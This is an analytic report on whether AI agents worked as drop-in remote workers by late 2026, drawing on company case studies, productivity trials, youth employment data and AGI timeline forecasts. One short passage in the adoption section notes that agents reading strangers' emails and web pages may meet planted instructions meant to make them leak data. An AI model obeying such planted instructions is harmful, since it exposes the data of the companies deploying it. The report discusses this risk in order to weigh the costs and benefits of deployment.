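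Annualized revenue at Cognition, which makes the AI agent Devin, grew from nearly $900 million in September 2026 to more than $1.4 billion in early December. That is strong evidence that Devin saves companies money or time. But whether Devin is a remote worker or a tool that remote workers use depends on how often an engineer has to step in, which revenue doesn't measure.

### Klarna's customer service

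Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made one of the earliest claims that an agent was doing the work of a large staff. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time human agents and expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

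In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept its AI assistant for routine questions.

The figure of 700 measures the volume of chats. An assistant can handle two-thirds of conversations by taking the easy ones, such as questions about when a payment is due, and leaving disputes that require judgment to people. Both the original claim and the admission about quality came from Klarna, so neither is an independent measure of how good the service was. But the admission went against the company's interest, and it came more than a year after the launch, when Klarna had had time to see the results.

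The reversal also dates from May 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. Klarna is still interested in them, and its *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announces a personal assistant that shops for customers over WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's experience is better evidence about how to judge such claims than about what an agent could do in its call center today.

### Companies that reorganized, and companies that gave up

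Anthropic's interview study, which covered 66 interviews and nearly 300 uses of AI, is the most detailed recent look at companies outside the AI industry. According to the Czech site AI Founders (*AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci*, 2026), the greatest value came from uses for which companies had created new roles or approval processes, or rebuilt whole departments around the model. Tools that didn't change anyone's job, such as help with presentations, were easy to introduce but also easy to forget.

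A drop-in worker ought to produce a worker's value in an unchanged company, so this counts against the prediction, at least for the AI of 2026. But the newest products are agents with their own accounts and a month of context, so the small value of a presentation helper is weak evidence about them. A company might also get the most from excellent human hires by reorganizing around them. Anthropic interviewed only its own customers, though a seller is unlikely to invent the finding that its simplest products are forgettable.

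Some companies built automation that worked and then abandoned it. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 about Anthropic's study of 58 companies, describes a law firm that returned to its old process after staff objected. At another firm, a central team built tools that became "zombie" applications because the lawyers barely used them. A better model might not have saved either project. But a real drop-in worker would join the existing process, so staff should have less to object to.

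Employees often have little to gain from cooperating with AI deployments. According to 虎嗅网, only 7% of the uses with a clear benefit helped employees directly. One executive found that staff would not say AI was saving them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs.

When employees use agents heavily, they may create extra work for their colleagues. Interviewees spoke of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions sent to the IT team. Recipients need much longer to work out what such a message means than the seconds the sender spent on it. An experienced employee would know that nobody reads a seven-page request.

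*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Terry, 2026) found similar problems with a persistent, proactive agent used by several teams at a large technology company. The agent ran into unwritten rules about how people worked together, and staff had to negotiate what kind of colleague it was and how far to trust it. This is qualitative evidence from one company, so it doesn't show how often such problems occur. But a technology company should be one of the easier places for an agent to fit in.

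### Whole tasks, or help with them

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classifies conversations as automation or augmentation. A conversation is automation if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, and augmentation if the user learns something, gets feedback or works through the task with Claude.

Companies that build Claude into their own software use it mostly for automation, which made up 77% of this use in September 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025). People who chat with Claude on its website collaborate with it more often. In January 2026, Anthropic found that this collaboration, which it calls augmentation, had risen to just over half of website conversations, while automation still dominated in companies' software.

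Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the latest edition, shows that people delegate more in some products than in others, though it gives no new overall split. When people write a blog post or article in Claude's chat app or in Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produces a blog post or article has a single human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code users also left more decisions to the model, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. Two-thirds of this difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully.

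Part of the gap remained when people used the same model in both products. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling, because the software around the model seems to affect how much people entrust to it. Alternatively, people who like to delegate may choose Claude Code.

People stay more involved when they use Claude for better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude also wrote more in each turn. If agents were taking over better-paid work completely, people should have been less involved in it.

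The June report also included a survey of about 9,700 regular users, about 30% of whom worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks by itself within a year. People with at least 15 years of experience estimated the share of tasks AI could do today at about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that depends on judgment and knowledge of the situation, both of which onboarding is meant to supply.

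None of these figures measures the automation of jobs. Asking Claude to translate one document counts as automation, even if the person who asked then edits the translation, sends it to a client and handles any complaints.

### How many companies use agents

Survey results on agent use differ because the questions differ. In a survey by Anthropic, 57% of organizations said they deployed agents for work with several stages, including 16% that used them for processes involving more than one team. Work across teams is closer to what a remote worker would do, since most jobs involve other departments. Both figures may overstate adoption, because Anthropic sells agents and a small trial may count as deployment.

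McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* found that 23% of respondents' organizations were scaling up agents somewhere in the business and another 39% were experimenting with them. No more than 10% were scaling up agents in any single business function, such as marketing or finance. The combined 62% that were scaling up or experimenting is close to Anthropic's 57%, which suggests that Anthropic's figure includes many experiments.

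In mid-2025, fewer than one in ten businesses surveyed by the US Census Bureau said they used AI of any kind to produce goods or services. The survey covers businesses of all sizes, most of them small, whereas surveys of large companies exclude most employers. The figure is too old to be a good guide to December 2026, and it doesn't separate agents from chatbots.

Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, reports that about half of American workers said they used AI in January 2026. The spread of Muse and Dots suggests that workers are also adopting agents before their employers do. Lorica predicts that knowledge workers will use personal agents widely in 2027, which could well happen even if none of those agents works as a drop-in remote worker.

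### What gets in the way

Checking the agents' work is the most common complaint. AI Founders gives The Decoder's count of the obstacles in Anthropic's interviews:

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to check | 49 |
| Resistance from staff | 43 |
| Need for expert review and testing | 42 |
| Skeptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

About 19% of the uses had not yet produced any business value. In roughly a quarter of those, or 5% of all uses, checking had taken up the time that the AI saved. AI Founders argues that a better model will lengthen the queue of work to be checked because it will produce more. This is true only if people keep checking everything. Managers don't read every email a trusted employee sends, and they could also check less of an agent's work once it has a long enough record of reliability.

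Liability makes it harder for companies to reduce human checks on agents' work. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) describes companies that have put agents on their organization charts without settling who answers for them when they fail. An employer can discipline or dismiss an employee who approves a bad payment, but when an agent approves one, the blame falls on the agent's supervisor. A sensible supervisor will therefore want to see the payment first.

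Even an agent that does good work can be a security risk. It reads emails and web pages from strangers, and some may contain instructions meant to make it leak data. Limiting what the agent can see reduces the risk but also makes it less useful. Employees don't always weigh this tradeoff carefully. For example, Muse kept spreading through companies after a security flaw was publicly disclosed.

The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI want more data from industries such as finance, biotechnology and energy to build superhuman AI for those fields, and that many companies don't trust them with it. But an agent needs a company's background knowledge to do its job. A model trained on a bank's methods could serve all of the bank's competitors at once, whereas an employee who leaves might take those methods to only one. Contracts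 can forbid such training, but the bank has to trust the developer to comply.

Regulation came up only four times in the interviews. Aschenbrenner allowed that the law might hold AI back, but it explains very little of the difficulty at these companies. The sample leaves out any company that the law had kept from using Claude, so regulation may matter more in hospitals and courts than the interviews suggest.

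## Effects on productivity and employment

If companies were using AI agents as drop-in remote workers, output per employee should rise fastest at the companies that used them most. Hiring should slow in jobs that people can do remotely, and employment in those jobs should eventually fall, among experienced staff as well as beginners. With enough of these agents in use, national productivity would grow unusually fast.

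Data up to mid-2026 show little sign of the effects that drop-in remote workers would be expected to have. Employment has weakened among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, and developers probably work faster with AI. But total employment has held up, and US productivity growth has not clearly changed.

### Why a capable worker might leave little trace at first

If people could do a third of all work remotely, and agents took over 3% of that work in their first year, the agents would be doing 1% of all work. If the people they replaced found equally productive jobs, output would rise by about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from growth in an ordinary good year. If the agents took over 30% of remote work, output would rise by about 10%, and economists would almost certainly notice.

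Employment could also fall slowly, because a company can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. If 10% of the staff in an occupation leave each year and nobody replaces them, the occupation takes more than six years to shrink by half. Even if an agent needs no new workflows, a company has to review its security, test it and negotiate a contract before adopting it.

Employment statistics also lag, and the most recent data in the studies below end in June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A drop-in worker could therefore exist for a year or more before its effects were clear in national figures. A much longer delay would be hard to reconcile with the idea that such a worker needs little integration.

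### Developers with and without AI

METR's trial in early 2025 is now mainly of historical interest because the tools it tested were much weaker than today's. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR paid them $150 an hour and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought, on average, that it had made them roughly a fifth faster.

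METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates suggest that AI saved time, though neither rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which are the tasks where AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay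 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, so the hours recorded for the first task no longer show how much time the agent saved. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or setting the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but even fewer developers might agree to that.

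Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording, while the median estimate for speed was 3 times. Value can increase less than speed because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

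These answers are weak evidence of the size of the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

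### Office workers with an AI assistant

The largest workplace trial covers a much wider range of jobs but much older technology. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Microsoft's software recorded how they spent their time over six months, but not what they wrote. (Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.)

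Workers who got Copilot spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Many of them rarely used it, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who used it in at least half the weeks. These regular users saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the 11.7 hours the average worker had spent on email. They may also have finished documents 5% to 25% faster.

People used Copilot most in meetings, but the time they spent in meetings did not change. Dillon and colleagues also did not detect any shift in the kind of work people did. They suggest that workers can change how they handle their own email, but need their colleagues' cooperation to change a meeting or hand over a responsibility. The median worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. Use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another.

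In both trials, a person remained responsible for every task, so the trials tested AI as an assistant. They can show that AI saves some of a person's time, but not that it makes hiring that person unnecessary, as a drop-in worker is supposed to do. A direct test would randomly fill half of a few hundred vacancies with agents and the other half with people, then compare what the teams delivered after six months.

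### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment data bear more directly on whether AI replaces workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, a payroll processor. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. The paper ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models and divides them into five groups.

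Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among workers of all ages in the sample, employment grew 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed group.

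The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mostly to automate tasks, and don't appear where people use it mostly to help with their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling the gap an effect of AI. The table shows how much further young workers' employment fell in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, after adjustment for other differences between the occupations. The researchers ran the comparison on two sets of firms, one that ADP had tracked since 2018 and another since 2021.

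| Adjustment | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | 5.9 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 5.1 points |

The adjustment for education matters most, and with all three adjustments neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case adjusting for education is right and AI accounts for much less of the gap. Or AI may be good at exactly what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, which makes the second explanation less convincing. But Brynjolfsson and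 colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

The sample is another source of doubt. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Even if AI did cause most of the gap, the pattern would look more like the effect of a good tool than of a drop-in worker. By the same measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, when the best agents had a 50% time horizon of a few hours at most. It had grown by about half a percentage point a month since ChatGPT's release, and it grew slightly more slowly over the next 11 months, while agents improved several times over. A company that gives its senior staff a tool for routine work needs fewer beginners, but one that could hire drop-in workers would need fewer senior staff as well.

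### Evidence from other countries

The French results are similar, at least for hiring. *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank on 8 October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

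Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and argues that the more a job is done from home, the easier it is to automate. That is what the prediction of a drop-in remote worker would suggest. But remote work could also reduce junior hiring without AI, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI, according to the research review in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, most of the gap they had found remained.

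Canadian researchers have found less evidence of an effect. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for workers under 30 and for people with less education, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Language models mostly affect office work, so they are unlikely to explain the weaker growth among less educated workers. A later Statistics Canada study, from November 2026, also found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

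The Canadian evidence is mixed. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen since 2019 for workers in highly exposed occupations, relative to others, because unemployed people had more trouble finding such jobs. The rate at which people lost or left these jobs stayed about the same as elsewhere. This matches the American and French pattern of fewer hires without more layoffs, but because the change is measured from 2019, it may have begun before ChatGPT.

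OECD (2026) similarly concludes that young people's job prospects have worsened across its member countries, especially for graduates, but that the decline began before large language models and current evidence does not show that AI is responsible.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Announced layoffs seem like more direct evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. ADP pays about 26 million Americans, or one in six US workers, which implies a total of roughly 156 million workers. The cuts equal about 0.06% of that total.

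A company's explanation for its layoffs is also unreliable. Managers may prefer telling investors that they are adopting AI to admitting that sales are weak or that they hired too many people. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, warns that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. A company may also say it cut jobs "because of AI" when it needs the money for data centers, whether or not agents do the work of the people who left.

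The count could also be too low, because it omits vacancies that companies decided not to fill. This may be the larger error, since the payroll studies consistently point to reduced hiring. But it doesn't make the announced layoffs better evidence that agents replaced people.

### Whether the jump in value has begun

Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom" should be visible in national statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, tracks 12 US indicators that should change if AI is transforming the economy. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two strong evidence.

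The two strong results are less impressive than they sound. One of them, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, should climb toward 100% if machines could replace people in general. It is rising, but it was already rising long before generative AI. A boom in data center construction would produce one of the mild results, the growing share of computers and similar equipment in what businesses own, even if no agent could do a worker's job. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital, is more relevant because it should rise if agents make companies more efficient, but its growth did not depart from recent levels.

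The seven negative results are not strong evidence against the prediction either. By "transformation", the lab means explosive growth driven by AI, and an agent could pass every test for a drop-in worker well before it produced such growth. Aschenbrenner also didn't expect the worker until about 2027, so both his account and the view that the worker is still far off predict modest gains in May 2026. The indicators count against any claim that the jump had already begun.

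The weak effects could mean either that the drop-in worker did not exist by mid-2026 or that it existed and companies were slow to adopt it. Some evidence favors slow adoption. In a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that two-thirds used generative AI, but only 31% of those had seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains, and a moderately negative effect on employment, over the next three years. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main difficulty is now getting lasting improvements from AI, rather than adopting it. However, if a firm uses AI and still sees no productivity gain, that AI is probably not comparable to a new employee.

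Coding agents became so popular during 2025 that METR struggled to find developers willing to do half their work without them. This supports Patel's view that a true drop-in worker would spread quickly.

Slow adoption could hide the effect of such workers on national employment, but the effect should be visible at the companies that adopted AI first. The evidence from those companies is mixed. In France, firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's review describes a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard in which young workers in exposed jobs also fell behind, but no more at firms that encouraged AI use than at firms that didn't. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed. Firms that adopt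 AI may differ in other ways, and even this result suggests that AI took over junior tasks rather than whole jobs at every level.

The first reading is therefore the better one for the period up to mid-2026. It also fits the direct tests. In March 2026, even OpenAI's agents usually could not finish a few hours' work without help, so companies had no capable AI worker to adopt.

The second reading could become correct as agents improve. If AI agents became capable of drop-in remote work in late 2027, national statistics might not show the effect until 2029. Comparing payroll records from the companies that used the agents most with records from similar companies that didn't use them could show it within months.

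## What forecasters expect for 2027

Few forecasters ask when drop-in remote workers will arrive. They ask about related milestones, and their dates differ by more than 20 years. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set out the reasons. Earlier in the year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave median dates of 2050 and 2047 for AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all office work. (Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.)

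These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the milestones are different.

| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 (AI Futures Project) |
| Automated AI researcher | The step after OpenAI's research intern, which handles well-defined tasks under a person's direction | March 2028 (OpenAI's target) |
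| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 (AI Futures Project) |
| AGI, as the panel defined it | A product outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

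A drop-in remote worker only has to be about as good as a competent employee, but it has to be that good across a normal range of computer-based jobs. A superhuman AI researcher that could not do payroll would not qualify. A drop-in worker could still arrive long before the panel's AGI, because many employers would gladly use an agent that matched their average accountant.

Top-expert-dominating AI would have all the skills a drop-in worker needs. But an AI company could keep such a system for its own use, and then other employers couldn't use it.

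### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had estimated a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

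The group then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speedup from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
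| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets AI speed up its own improvement. Its date moves later if the runs also have to match a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026.

The methods agree fairly well, but their evidence overlaps, since most depend on a recent burst of progress or on what AI companies and their staff report about themselves. If Anthropic's overall speedup is only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives an AI effect of about 1.2 times, and the case for 2027 is much weaker.

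Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that their modeling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also noted that researchers may overestimate how much AI helps them. They had not established why their earlier model was so wrong, which is a good reason to be cautious about its new dates. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development very much.

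In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people revising their forecasts were correcting an old mistake, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing rapid progress.

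Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises a problem that matters more for remote work. He argues that METR's findings, which he had largely confirmed in an earlier explainer, concern only the automation of AI research. In his view, they don't show that an automated AI researcher could quickly produce AI that is good at everything else, because that may require data that is slow to collect in other fields. He also thinks computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

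An insurer, for example, would have no direct use for an AI researcher. Someone, or the AI researcher itself, would still have to adapt it to handle claims. The AI Futures Project expects this to be quick, but METR's assessment provides no evidence on how long it would take.

### OpenAI's target for an automated researcher

OpenAI's target of March 2028 is three months after the end of 2027, though it fits the range of 2027 to 2028 that Aschenbrenner gave Patel. The target is also a goal rather than a forecast, and a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff or attract investors.

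In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI considered its systems "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". It expected that AI would "soon" do tasks that take a person days or weeks, and was fairly confident that AI would make more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond.

Almost a year later, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The remaining 20% of the way may be the hardest part if it includes working alone for weeks. OpenAI judged its own research intern, so a claim to have built an automated researcher will be more credible if outsiders can see which research the system chose, how long it worked and how often people corrected it.

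### What the expert panel expects

The panel's 2050 is not quite the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI existed. The median expert said 80%. The 2050 median assumes that this happens, as does a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the other 20% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039 and moves the even-odds date to around 2057. (This combines medians from separate questions, so it is only a rough estimate.)

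A late date is understandable given the definition. An AI that outperformed excellent accountants, lawyers and programmers would still not meet it if it fell short in one other office occupation. The date therefore depends on the hardest occupation, whereas an employer hiring a remote worker needs only one job done.

The panel's short-term forecasts have already proved too cautious. The panel answered the survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

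The median expert also gave even odds that an 80% horizon of eight hours would arrive by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The best agents may already have reached that horizon, by the rough estimate from METR's November results.

This is a reason to expect AGI as the panel defines it before 2050, but not necessarily decades before, because an AI could become very good at METR's tasks and still be mediocre at recruiting.

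### Forecasts that have come due

Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, but within two months she had abandoned that figure as too low. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had already raised her figure in case growth had sped up. Even a careful forecast can be too low, because small differences in the doubling time make a large difference by the end of a year.

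Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who replied to Patel, has also misjudged the pace. In August 2025, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he thought AI was unlikely to reach 80% success on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. An 80% horizon of eight hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 167 hours, a working month, in March 2028, so he may still be right, but only by a few months.

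The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts first later, then earlier. In December 2025, eight months after *AI 2027* came out, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software engineering.

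In August 2026 the group changed its method but barely changed its dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. The same uncertainty applies to a drop-in worker, because no particular number of hours guarantees that an agent can hold a job.

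Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a group that has moved its dates by years within 12 months could easily move them again. Other forecasters have changed their dates at similar times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which tracks individual predictions, finds that only one person moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. They were probably reacting to many of the same results, so the number of people who now expect AGI soon is weaker evidence than it looks.

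Predictions of AI employees have tended to be too optimistic. Altman was only half right when he suggested that agents might join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce. Some companies were using agents by that October, but the best agent could do only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei also described it as able to work alone for days or weeks. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so the company would need very rapid progress to meet the whole description by early 2027.

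People who extrapolated test results have often underestimated how quickly agents would improve, while company leaders promising AI colleagues have overestimated it. Both errors make sense if agents improve faster at tasks researchers can easily measure than at whole jobs.

### How scorecards grade the 2024 essay

The *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) of *Situational Awareness* quotes Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI remote workers would "start to widely automate software engineering and other cognitive jobs" by "2027/28". The reviewer's intuition was that this would not happen, but the reviewer admitted that this intuition had been wrong about AI several times. The main gap at the time was computer use, where agents mostly failed. Agents have since become good at short computer tasks, so this reason for doubt is much weaker now.

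Later scorecards are less specific about agents. In June, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which its author wrote with substantial help from Claude, graded the prediction of AGI by 2027 as "Open". It rated coding agents as strong but found no demonstration of AI carrying out research alone from start to finish. Its author will grade the prediction wrong if AI has not automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028, but had not yet defined "meaningful" in June. An agent could meet a loose definition and still be far from replacing an engineer.

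The scorecard includes a more relevant test for another prediction, that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. The author rated this "On track" but will change the grade if, by the end of 2026, leading models can't complete most representative entry-level office tasks without a person fixing the work afterwards. The result will depend heavily on which tasks count as representative. The best models passed 50% on GDPval long ago, but the best agent still scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, and neither test is limited to entry-level work.

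*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) finds that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it checked had held up by May 2026, while most of the political ones had not. It leaves the AGI date open and does not grade agents separately. It suggests that Aschenbrenner predicts well when he extends regular trends, such as growth in computing, and badly when the outcome depends on political decisions. The remote worker prediction depends partly on a trend in AI ability and partly on how employers decide to use it, so his record on computing power supports only the part about ability.

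His dismissal of start-ups built around existing models has held up less well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* cites Cursor, a coding tool whose annualized revenue reached roughly $500 million by late 2025. Harris's AI-assisted evaluation, *How did Leo do* (2026), describes revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the most generous figure in March was $60 billion. That is a modest error for a two-year forecast of such rapid growth, and the revenue figures don't show whether customers were paying for tools or for workers.

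### Why informed people disagree

The AI Futures Project gives most weight to the pace of research inside AI companies. It reasons that if AI can take over that research, it can also help build whatever abilities agents still lack as remote workers, so AI that can do any office job should follow soon after. Aschenbrenner's reasoning is similar. People who doubt that it would follow so soon can accept METR's assessment of Anthropic and still expect agents to struggle in other jobs for years.

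The size of the gap between kinds of work is uncertain even within software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, though he had expected them to be only four times as long. He estimates that horizons on randomly selected tasks at AI companies are a third to a half as long as METR's. Based on METR's recent figure of 40 hours, horizons would be 800 hours on the easily checked tasks and 13 to 20 hours on the randomly selected company tasks. The second estimate may be too high, since OpenAI's October results suggest a horizon of only about two hours on real work.

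Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give more weight to work that is hard to check. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they first tested whether agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Results of this kind go out of date quickly, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models and scaffolds.

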